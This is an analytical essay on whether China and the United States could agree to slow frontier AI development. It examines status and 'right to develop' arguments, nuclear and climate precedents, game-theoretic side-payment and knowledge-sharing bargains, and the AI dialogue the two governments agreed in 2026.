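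China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's story, as The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* noted. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said on 26 September that China attached importance to the American position and respected its choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Two days later Guo was still calling the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". In November Bessent used "SI" to describe the Shenzhen meeting while Xinhua wrote "AI", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

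Chinese regulations and standards already use the term "artificial intelligence", and most researchers use "superintelligence" for something that nobody has built. These are simpler explanations for Beijing's wording than status, though Beijing may also have wanted to avoid adopting a word that Washington had chosen for it. Neither government made the wording a condition for talks, so any loss of status at stake was small.

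Each side could use its own name for the dialogue without disputing the other's. Two governments can't each use their own version of a compute ratio, because both have to sign the same numbers.

### The case that status doesn't matter

Many theorists of international politics give status no independent role in conflicts between major powers, as Anne Clunan's chapter *Why Status Matters in World Politics* acknowledges. Realists accept that states seek prestige, but mostly as a source of influence. Status and material motives are also hard to separate, because an aircraft carrier, for example, brings both prestige and military power. In the round table, Kanti Bajpai makes this objection to Ward, noting that the rising powers Ward studies also wanted territory, military strength and economic rights. He finds China's motives just as hard to identify. Its assertiveness in the South China Sea,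 for instance, could come from security concerns or from a great power's wish for its own sphere of influence.

Ward answers that he is trying to explain only some of what a rising power does. He looks for moments when a state abandoned a cautious policy that had been working, and asks what had just happened. But he doesn't estimate how much status mattered compared with other motives.

Seeking status also often fails. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Marina Duque finds in her book that expensive efforts such as building nuclear weapons rarely bring higher status. Renshon, however, finds that starting and winning conflicts raises status. If Duque is right, a government that builds AI mainly to gain recognition will probably be disappointed, though it may try anyway.

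China has also accepted unequal terms when the benefits were large enough. When it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it let other members treat it as a non-market economy in some trade disputes for 15 years. But membership brought prestige as well as trade, so this case is also consistent with the view that status shapes what states will accept.

### Evidence that would separate the two motives

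A trailing power's public complaints about dignity don't prove that it rejects a limit because it feels humiliated. It has a reason to call the limit humiliating even if it doesn't mind, because the complaint may win it better terms. Records of private discussions would be more informative, especially if officials talked about status among themselves.

Timing can also help test the status explanation. Ward argues that the Kaiser called his war council in December 1912 because he resented British obstruction, and that there was no new evidence about Russian strength. If China hardened its position on AI limits soon after a public slight, while its access to chips and its forecasts of the race stayed the same, that would support the status explanation.

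The best test of whether status drives a refusal would be to offer China the same limits in two forms. One treaty could list 100 units of compute for the United States and 50 for China. Another could set a common formula, based on a measure such as existing power supply, that produced the same two numbers. If Beijing refused the first and accepted the second, it would probably be objecting to the lower rank. The formula would have to be fixed in advance, because otherwise China might accept it in the hope of gaining from it later.

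The American 2:1 rule on H200 chips resembles the first form, and Beijing largely turned the chips down. But Washington set the ratio unilaterally and asked for no restraint in return. Beijing's wish to protect its own chipmakers is also enough to explain the refusal.

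## Restraint described as containment, and claims to a right to develop AI

When Chinese officials object to limits on AI, they usually talk about development rather than pride. They argue that every country has an equal right to build and use AI, and that leading countries invoke national security to deny others that right. The argument appeals to many governments that don't care whether China ranks first or second. Some of them made the same argument decades ago about nuclear weapons and carbon emissions.

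### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed. Amodei also asked the US government to tighten its controls on China. Chinese officials and newspaper commentators responded over the next few days, and foreign reports often did not distinguish between them.

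Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on Monday that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest, and asked all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* noted that he did not comment directly on the proposal to slow down.

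"Fear-mongering" may also be a misleading translation. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* translated the same words as "spreading threat narratives", which is closer to the Chinese text that Sputnik's Chinese service printed. The reporter had asked Guo about both the calls for a slowdown and the claim that Chinese AI might endanger American security. So Guo may have been objecting to talk of a Chinese threat rather than to warnings about AI itself. That reading fits better with the safety framework China published the same day, which included a warning about AI that people can't control.

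In an article published on Sunday, State Security Minister Chen Yixin named monopoly as the fourth of six risks. In extracts printed by JRJ, a Chinese financial site, he complained that "certain countries" use their lead in theory, models and computing power to keep technology from others in the name of "safeguarding national security". He listed their methods as company blacklists, export controls, monopolised standards and closed ecosystems.

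Accounts of the article differ on whether Chen was answering Amodei. The Insider, citing the Washington Post, reported that Chen linked the slowdown proposal directly to American export controls. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, found no mention of the slowdown calls and no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. Bloomberg's version is more plausible, since a minister's signed article in an official magazine probably took longer than a day to prepare. Chen was complaining about controls that already existed, and in July Xi Jinping had made a similar complaint about stretching the concept of national security.

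The charge of containment came from a Global Times commentary, *Targeting China's AI*, which called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" on 13 September. Global Times belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, so its views aren't independent of the party, but they aren't government policy either. The commentary objected to three of Amodei's measures: a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, a crackdown on distillation, and better security against the theft of models. It is odd to call the last measure containment, because a company that protects its own models doesn't deprive China of anything it had a right to.

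Three days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that Chinese experts saw no real difference between Americans who wanted to slow down and those who wanted to race. Both, in their view, wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader struggling to keep its lead would like all its rivals to slow down. He also predicted that no American company would slow down itself.

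If slowing down and speeding up both count as containment, no American decision about the pace of AI could disprove the charge. But both American camps wanted to stay ahead of China, and neither proposed giving up chip controls in return for a joint slowdown. The charge therefore has some force against the controls but very little against the slowdown.

Chinese commentators can also read too much into an American think tank's report. Another September editorial in Global Times, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, attacked a report by the Center for a New American Security in Washington. According to the editorial, the report discussed military strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. The editorial took this as evidence that containment was turning into "fantasies of force", and suggested that the ideas might later become official policy. Neither a think tank's list of extreme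 options nor a Global Times editorial is a government decision, though each makes the other side more suspicious.

Other Chinese commentary was friendlier. In the China Daily article *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, treated guardrails for AI as a responsibility that China and the United States share. By 28 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, Guo was calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in a "fairer and more equitable" system.

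### The argument, step by step

Nobody in this exchange set the argument out formally, but it has four parts.

1. The countries that are ahead in AI got there without anyone limiting them.
2. The limits now on offer would bind countries that are still catching up.
3. The leaders withhold the benefits of what they have built, so those countries can't simply buy them.
4. Therefore a rule that asks the same restraint of everyone costs the countries behind more than it costs the leaders.

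The first premise is mostly true. No treaty or foreign government stopped American companies from training larger models. For years, the same was true of Chinese companies. Cai described how that changed in an August 2026 interview with the Chinese site Guancha. In Donald Trump's first term, the United States acted against particular companies, such as Huawei. Under Joe Biden, it restricted the whole supply chain for advanced AI, from chip design and memory to software tools. In Trump's second term, it made AI part of a wider technology diplomacy.

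Chinese writers can point to events in June 2026 to support the third premise. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that the American government demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline for everyone. Beijing has also rejected American complaints about distillation, which it called a common industry practice, and accused Washington of a "double standard" and of seeking a "monopoly" (La Opinión, *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU*, 2026).

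This premise is much truer of China than of other countries. People in India and Brazil can use ordinary American chatbots, often for free, while Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

Whether it is fair to call restraint containment depends on the limit proposed. It is fair for a freeze, which keeps the trailing country behind. A common cap stops the leader first, so it would favour the trailing country, provided that country can get the chips.

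### From an initiative to an organisation

In October 2023, a year after the first broad American chip controls, China asserted a right to develop AI in a diplomatic text. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) among others, calls on countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security" and states that all of them, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups, but it leaves room for safety limits, since it also calls for testing according to risk and for keeping AI under human control.

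The words "develop and use" cover two claims. Almost every government wants its people to be able to use AI, but very few could build a frontier model even if nobody tried to stop them. China can combine the two claims to present its dispute with Washington over advanced chips as part of a cause that most of the world supports.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the one in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led the one in July, on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. More than 140 countries sponsored the Chinese text, including the United States. The United States could do so without loosening its controls on chip exports, because such resolutions aren't binding and training programmes don't require chip sales. Both texts also left out military uses of AI, which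 are the main reason the United States gives for those controls.

China's action plan of July 2025 turned the general right to develop AI into a list of practical needs, such as data centres, computing power, shared standards and open-source software, with special help for developing countries. Alongside the plan, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement.

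That is about 15 percent of the UN's members, and roughly a fifth of the number of countries that sponsored China's resolution. Joining an organisation is a bigger commitment than sponsoring a resolution, and more countries may join later. Still, the difference suggests that many governments support the principle but are less keen on China leading the effort.

### What India, Brazil and other states want

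India is a good test of how widely the argument appeals, because it has long complained about technological exclusion and is also a rival of China. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. The summit's main products included a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources.

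Both superpowers could sign because the declaration requires neither to slow down or give up an advantage. India didn't ask for parity with either. In the same week it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on secure supply chains for chips and AI. Global Times lists Pax Silica among Washington's attempts to shut China out. India has therefore spoken of equal access while seeking that access from the United States, the leading AI power.

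India has its own reasons to dislike restraint, and "Innovation over Restraint" is one of the seven principles in its government's AI guidelines of November 2025. But a limit on frontier systems would barely affect India for now. The government's shared computing pool had about 38,000 AI chips at the start of 2026. Even if each were as powerful as an Nvidia H100, the pool would have to grow about fiftyfold to match China's present stock of compute. India's private data centres have more chips, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

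Brazil worries more about companies. When it chaired the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2025, the group's leaders said in a statement on AI that the UN should be at the centre of governance, and they defended each country's right to benefit from AI and write its own rules. President Lula has repeatedly warned against letting a few countries and billionaires control AI. Brazil also wants to regulate AI, and in December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that would impose stricter duties on riskier systems. A government with these views might not mind if American companies slowed down, so long as Brazil could still use and adapt what they had already built.

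The United Arab Emirates has money and energy but needs foreign chips. In May 2025 it reached a preliminary deal with the United States that would reportedly let it import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. African governments met in Kigali in April 2025 and proposed a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, skills and local companies. Neither the Emirates nor the African states are asking for parity with the leading AI powers.

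In the Roussel model, a laggard refuses to pause because racing gives it a real chance to win. A state with no such chance has much less to lose from a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses 2 units of benefit from a two-year pause because useful new models reach it two years later. If the pause also lowers the chance of a disaster that would do 100 units of harm by 3 percentage points, the country gains 3 units and should support it. Countries far behind ought to be the easiest to win over, if they believe in the danger and trust that they will keep their access. Their summit texts are mostly about access, which suggests that many of them doubt the danger, their future access, or both.

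### Bombs, tests and carbon

China made a similar argument in 1963. That summer the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Americans and Soviets had already carried out more than 500 tests between them and could continue underground, while China had carried out none.

In a statement on 31 July, the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud" and said the three powers were trying to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly and bind the hands of all the peace-loving countries". It proposed instead that every country destroy all its nuclear weapons, which it knew the three powers wouldn't accept. China exploded its first bomb above ground in October 1964.

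India made the same argument against the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had first tested a little over two years before that date. India did not qualify, and it refused to sign. After India's tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, defended them in a *Foreign Affairs* article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He wrote that India's "moralistic nuclear policy and restraint" had "paid no measurable dividends".

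By 2016 China was one of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. When India tried that year to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for trade in nuclear technology, China objected that India had not signed the treaty. China had attacked a nuclear monopoly in 1963, but now it was helping to keep another country out. It had real worries about India's weapons, as the Americans had once had about China's. Still, it is hard to believe that China's opposition to nuclear monopoly was ever independent of its own position.

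Climate negotiators accepted the argument. The UN climate convention of 1992 gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" and asked rich countries to take the lead. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set binding emission targets for industrialised countries only. This brought developing countries in, but the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the protocol. Months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound America without setting limits for developing countries too.

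About ten years after Kyoto, China's annual emissions passed America's, while China still had no binding target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped Kyoto's sharp division between developed and developing countries and let every country set its own goal. Nearly every country signed, but the goals were often too weak. An AI agreement that exempted every country behind the leader would probably meet the same objection in Washington, and sooner, because China's models are only months behind America's.

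The climate case also rests on a shared limit that past emissions have partly used up, and AI has no equivalent. Some of the carbon dioxide from a British factory in 1900 is still in the air, so early industrialisers took room that latecomers now need. Training an American model in 2023 didn't reduce how much AI other countries could safely develop, because the danger comes mainly from the systems built next. The leader's unrestricted start did leave it with an advantage in chips, money and experience. That is a reason for it to share, but it doesn't make another dangerous system any safer.

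### Where the argument holds

The argument is strongest when a limit is combined with export controls. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the laggard 20, and a treaty caps both at 300. The leader triples its compute in a year and reaches the cap. If controls hold the laggard's growth to 10 percent a year, it has 22 units by then, and the gap has widened from 5:1 to almost 14:1. At that rate the laggard would need about 28 years to reach the cap, so the controls would hold it back even though the treaty sets the same limit for both states.

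A state deciding whether to sign has to consider everything that will bind it, including the controls, even though they came first and serve a separate purpose. This is a weakness of Amodei's proposal from Beijing's point of view, and calling the slowdown a sincere safety measure doesn't remove it.

The claim to a right to develop AI is much weaker when the danger falls on everyone, because such a right can't easily include a right to endanger other people without asking them. A trailing country that races accepts the risk of catastrophe for a chance of winning, but a country outside the race bears the same risk without that chance. China's above-ground nuclear tests after 1964 also put other countries at risk, since the fallout crossed its borders.

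This argument also applies to the leader, whose racing is even more dangerous than the laggard's in the Roussel model. The shared danger is a good reason to refuse the laggard an exemption, but it does not justify the leader's continuing to race.

Most developing countries are also so far below any likely ceiling that it wouldn't restrict them for many years. They could still lose indirectly, because the open models they rely on follow the frontier by some months, and a halt at the frontier would eventually slow the improvement of those models. But that is an argument about timing and access, and it doesn't show that Kenya or Peru needs the right to train the world's most powerful system.

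China also restricts AI at home. Companies must satisfy its regulators before offering AI services to the Chinese public. In November 2025, senior officials called for legal "red lines" to keep AI safe and controllable, according to China Daily (2025). Chen called in an article for a comprehensive system of risk control, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). According to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, Chinese leaders treat domestic regulation and the international race as separate matters.

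A government can accept its own rules and reject a rival's without contradicting itself, and China insisted on national sovereignty in its 2023 initiative. But its complaint about access to chips is inconsistent with its own controls on exports of rare earths and magnets, which it also justifies by national security. It is hard to see why security would be a good reason to withhold magnets but not chips. In 2025, shortages caused by China's controls forced some carmakers to pause production.

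### Belief and tactics

Some evidence suggests that people in China believe what they are saying. The claim to equal development appeared three years before American executives asked for a slower pace, so Beijing didn't invent it in reply. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose post spread widely in September, wrote that the most advanced AI "should be supplied to everyone, in an open and cheap way", in Zhang's translation. He was not speaking for the government, and he worried enough about censors to cut one passage short.

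Writing in the business newspaper Yicai in October, Li Yan of the state think tank CICIR accused the United States of using chip controls to monopolise the rewards of AI. Li also described loss of control as a danger to all of humanity and asked both countries to show restraint while they compete, which suggests that the accusation was not just an excuse to race.

Other evidence suggests that claims to a right to develop AI are tactical. Chen's article, as translated by Cowhig (2026), describes AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and calls for China to mobilise the whole nation's resources behind it. That is a plan to compete for the lead, which goes well beyond equal access. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thinks that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest rather than a shared mission. According to World Journal's account of his remarks to the New York Times,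 he read Chen's article as a signal that China would not trade political security for an international safety agreement.

Both explanations can be true, since a government can sincerely resent the controls and also notice that its resentment wins votes at the UN. Its actions when the principle conflicts with its interests would be a better test than its speeches. China is short of advanced chips, so sending a significant number of them to members of the new Shanghai organisation would be a sacrifice. So would letting Chinese companies keep releasing their best models openly after one of them had overtaken the Americans. If Beijing stopped such releases at that point, it would be repeating what it did with nuclear technology.

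China's sincerity may matter less to Washington than what China is asking for. India, Brazil and most of the 140 sponsors could accept a limit at the frontier if they kept their access to chips and models below it. That offer wouldn't satisfy Chen, who wants China to be at the frontier.

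## Bargains that could make restraint acceptable to both sides

In the Roussel model with a gap of 0.1 and *C* at 2, the laggard gains little by turning down a mutual pause. It expects 0.27 if both states pause and 0.34 if it races while the leader pauses, so an offer worth slightly more than 0.07 would make it prefer the mutual pause. The leader expects 0.73 from a mutual pause and 0.32 from a mutual race, so it could make a side payment and still be better off than in a race. A *side payment* is something of value that one party gives another so that it accepts an agreement it would otherwise refuse.

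### How much the leader can pay

The leader would pay at most 0.22 for a mutual pause, because beyond that it would do better by racing while the laggard pauses, which is worth 0.51 to it. If its only alternative were a mutual race, it would pay up to 0.41. The payment has to be between 0.07 and 0.22, and the leader must make it only while both states are pausing. With a payment of 0.15, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

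| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.19, 0.34 |
| **Leader races** | 0.51, −0.20 | 0.32, −0.07 |

With the payment, each state now prefers to pause if the other does. Neither wants to pause alone, however, so a mutual race is still stable, and the payment has only turned the race into an assurance game. If they choose at the same time, each should pause only if it is at least about 64 percent sure the other will too. A larger payment would make the laggard more willing to pause and the leader less willing. At a payment of 0.20, the laggard would need to be about 51 percent sure and the leader about 85 percent.

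Offering the payment of 0.15 also lets the leader stop first without losing ground, because it changes the laggard's best reply from racing to stopping. Lifland's proposal that the United States pause first and then negotiate would fit this example better if Washington named its offer when it paused.

Buying restraint looks even easier with a bigger lead. At a gap of 0.3, the smallest payment the laggard would accept to pause falls to about 0.05, and the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. Any payment between 0.05 and 0.19 therefore makes a mutual pause the only stable outcome. But each state in this model chooses only once, while a real leader has to keep paying.

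### Why a leader might stop paying

Stafford and Trager's "IAEA Solution" takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs. The full text is a July 2022 draft marked preliminary, so its details could change, but the public abstract gives the same main results.

In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI, and one starts ahead. The race ends when a state reaches "transformative AI", which requires an unknown level of knowledge. Each round has four steps.

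1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident, which harms both states.
3. The states learn whether either has reached transformative AI. If one has, it collects a benefit in every later round and the other bears a cost.
4. If nobody has, the state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

Ordinary knowledge is valuable as the two states develop AI. They split the benefit of what both know, and the leader keeps all the benefit of what only it knows. Shared knowledge carries no risk of accidents because the leader has already tried it out.

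The leader could pay the laggard money to stay out of research. But the leader would keep making discoveries, so the gap would grow and the laggard would become less of a threat. If, for illustration, a laggard five steps behind would no longer bother to race, the leader could stop paying at that point without consequence. The laggard foresees this, so it would quit the deal at four steps, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that and sees no point in paying at three, and the same reasoning unravels the deal back to the first day. This is the commitment problem again, because the deal gives the leader time to build a lead at which it no longer has a reason to keep its promise.

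In the knowledge-sharing pact that Stafford and Trager propose, the laggard stops doing research, and the leader gives it one older piece of knowledge each time the leader makes a discovery. This keeps the gap between them constant and preserves the laggard's ability to resume racing. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing permanently. Under the pact, the leader has a safe path to first place, the laggard keeps gaining knowledge, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

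In the model, payments work when discoveries are rare, because the gap widens so slowly that the laggard is happy to take the money. Payments fail but sharing works when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is probably far away. Ordinary discoveries in AI do come quickly, but experts disagree about how far away transformative AI is.

The unravelling also depends on the leader pulling ahead while it makes payments. If both states really stopped, the gap would grow only through whatever the pause didn't cover, such as better use of existing chips. A broad pause could therefore support payments for longer than a narrow one.

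### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

In this model, a laggard that is far enough behind will sometimes accept almost any deal, or give up without one. But if ordinary AI is valuable enough, even a hopeless laggard keeps doing research for the products, and then the leader has to want the pact as well.

In one example, a state loses 4 a round if it loses the race and gains 1 if it wins. Both sides accept the pact only when the laggard is two steps behind. If the gap is one step, the laggard refuses because it has too good a chance of winning. If the gap is three or more, the leader refuses because it expects to win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries.

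Lower stakes make the pact harder to reach. If the penalty for losing is 1 per round instead of 4, the laggard would accept at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because it no longer fears a race enough to give its discoveries away. The result holds only when the benefits of ordinary AI are in a middle range. If they are very high, no gap makes the pact acceptable to both sides.

Nobody knows whether a lead of six or seven months equals one step or three in the model. Even so, if Amodei's plan to widen the American lead puts the United States far enough ahead, it might have no reason to offer China anything unless Chinese accidents could do serious harm in America. In the model, a leader that fears the laggard's accidents enough will share however far ahead it is.

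The pact can withstand some cheating. In one version, the laggard can hide its research unless it openly uses what it finds or causes an accident. It may still prefer to comply if transformative AI is many rounds off or accidents are likely, because the leader will keep sharing knowledge with it. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, so the leader shares one piece of knowledge at fixed intervals. This pact can break down through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell whether the leader has found nothing new or is withholding knowledge. However, each version assumes that only one side can hide its research.

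The bigger objection for China is that, under the pact, only the laggard would have to stop, and it would permanently give up the chance to lead. Chinese companies also already get much of the leader's knowledge a few months late, by reading and copying its work and distilling its models, without promising anything in return. An American offer to share knowledge would have to include something they can't get that way.

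### The non-proliferation bargain

Stafford and Trager test the idea on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of these countries could build a bomb within ten years.

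The superpowers revised the draft Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from the second half of 1967. Article III now required that inspections not hamper peaceful nuclear work, and Article IV committed members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for such work. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

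The bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles the model's case of a middle-sized gap. The superpowers made concessions because some states were close to a bomb, and most of the other states accepted because they weren't very close. But alliances and security guarantees also persuaded states to forgo nuclear weapons, and one historian, Dane Swango, denies that the treaty was such a bargain. He argues that the United States hadn't committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it helped some non-members too.

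Civilian nuclear assistance may also have encouraged some states to seek weapons. Some studies find that recipients were more likely to do so, though one of these also finds that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a lively debate over whether the whole arrangement has done more harm than good. The risk is greater with AI because the same model can do civilian and military work, whereas a power reactor and a bomb are different objects.

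The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for an AI bargain with Brazil or the United Arab Emirates than for one with China. The treaty persuaded countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them in return for civilian nuclear technology, but China already had nuclear weapons and kept them.

### Chips in return for verified limits

The most obvious thing the United States could offer China is chips. In exchange, China might accept limits, verified by inspection, on its largest training runs or on openly releasing its most dangerous models. China would gain compute that it can't make itself, and the United States would learn where much of that compute was.

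As something the leader can offer in exchange for restraint, chips fall between cash and knowledge. The leader can stop supplying them at any time, as it can with cash. But chips already delivered, like shared knowledge, leave the laggard better able to race if the deal collapses, at least until they are out of date. This makes the leader's promise more believable, but it also makes the deal more dangerous for the leader. Chipmaking machines would increase both the credibility and the danger, so Beijing should value them most and Washington should be least willing to sell them.

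Delivering chips in small, regular batches, each after a clean inspection, would limit what either side could gain by cheating. Deliveries would have to continue for as long as the restraints did, because a trailing power that had received its last batch would have no further reason to comply. Chips age quickly, so a country that wants to stay near the frontier would keep needing new ones. But Beijing's reluctance to rely on H200s and Washington's changes of policy would make a schedule lasting years hard to agree on.

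### Narrowing the ratio in stages

An agreement could instead let the trailing state partly catch up. If *C* is 2 and a gap of 0.1 corresponds to a compute ratio of 5:1, as assumed before, both states would have a reason to comply at any final compute ratio between about 1.05:1 and 1.7:1.

Suppose the leader holds at 100 units while the laggard grows from 20 by half each year. The laggard has 30 units after one year, 45 after two, and almost 68 after three, passing the 1.7:1 mark late in the third year. Until then, it keeps the agreement only because it expects the gap to keep narrowing, and a leader that stopped the narrowing at 3:1 would probably restart the race. Small steps help because neither side loses much if the other breaks off.

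The leader worries that it will give up its lead and the agreement will then end. A mutual race from 1.4:1 is worth 0.17 to the leader, compared with 0.32 for a race from the original gap and 0.55 for a pause that holds. If the alternative is a mutual race now, the leader should accept the agreement when it thinks the chance of it lasting is at least 40 percent. That threshold isn't demanding, but failure would lead to a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

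### Promising to share the benefits

The leader could keep its lead and promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, which lowers *W* in the Roussel model. At a gap of 0.1, the laggard would match a pause once *W* fell to 0.79, which means it would have to trust that the loser of a safe race would still get about a fifth of what the winner gets. At a gap of 0.3, it would need about two fifths.

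Nobody could enforce a promise to share a fifth of the prize, even though that looks like a small amount to give up, because the winner would have to hand it over only after winning. A promise of access to the winner's models over the internet has the same problem, because the owner can cut it off, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026.

Benefits that arrive during the pause are more convincing than promises of later ones, as is shared ownership that the winner can't easily cancel. Goldstein and Salib suggested a joint laboratory of this kind in 2025, but it would require both governments to give up control of the technology they most want to control. Zaidi and Dafoe find that such radical schemes can win broad support when people face a technology that could destroy them, though the Baruch Plan failed despite having that support.

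### The leader slowing first

Some restraint might not need a deal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading company can find it in its own interest to wait for safety research while its rival catches up.

Suppose two companies are level with each other and with safety research. Full-speed progress by both would raise each one's profits by 20 percent a year, but safety research advances at only half of full speed. Racing would then add about 10 percentage points to each company's yearly profit growth, compared with staying at the safe pace set by safety research. If racing also adds a disaster risk of more than about 10 percent a year, both companies do better if they both keep to the safe pace.

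Racing is the only stable outcome of this type when risks are low, and pacing is the only one when they are high. In between, either can happen, so the companies could end up racing even when both would prefer not to. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, but even research at almost full speed wouldn't rule out a race. A leader that wants restraint could therefore help by publishing its safety methods. The United States set a small precedent during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union some basic techniques for preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions.

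Under this arrangement, the laggard accepts no limits until it draws level with the leader, so it has nothing to cheat on before then. The leader moves on average no faster than safety research, so a rival at full speed will eventually catch it. That is hard to accept for a government that has promised to win, and hidden progress makes it harder.

### An equal say in running the agreement

Giving both countries the same vote meets part of China's demand for respect without requiring the leader to give up any chips. It also settles who decides when a pause ends, a decision the leader otherwise tends to make.

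When the two powers vote on whether to continue a pause, the rule for a tie matters more than the vote itself. If the pause expires on a fixed date unless both agree to extend it, the leading power can wait for the date and resume with its lead intact. If the pause continues until both agree to lift it, the trailing power can hold out while it builds up whatever the pause doesn't cover. A fixed term long enough for the trailing power to reach an agreed ratio would give each side something to lose by stalling.

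Equal votes could also let a state accused of a breach block the finding, which is why Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishments. One answer is to let inspectors publish their findings without a vote and leave each side free to suspend its own part of the bargain, such as the next delivery of chips.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have not agreed to any of these exchanges. They took a first step after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when China confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments feared misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs. The visit brought no breakthrough on the main technology disputes, according to sociologist Junmin Wang in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved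 in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

The dialogue's purpose, set at the September summit in Washington, was "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), promised another exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Xi said during the visit that the technology must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

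Treasury Secretary Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech shortly before the November summit. He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* summarises the speech similarly and adds that Bessent wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences.

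The Shenzhen understanding on human control of military decisions rests on Bessent's account, which he gave to CNBC on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included it. The two leaders did join President Putin in a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

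Bessent left the scope unclear. He spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then of no autonomy for "major military actions", which is a much weaker rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI advice. He also said China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their enemies. The United States is moving in a similar direction. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that US defence chief Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

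Trump went further than Bessent after Shenzhen. He named no particular rule, but said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, as long as the rules didn't destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

### Did they succeed because they leave the gap alone?

A state can warn its rival about a runaway AI system, or keep an officer in charge of a missile, without falling behind in the AI race. Bessent came close to saying so in his CNBC interview. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened the limits on China's access to chips.

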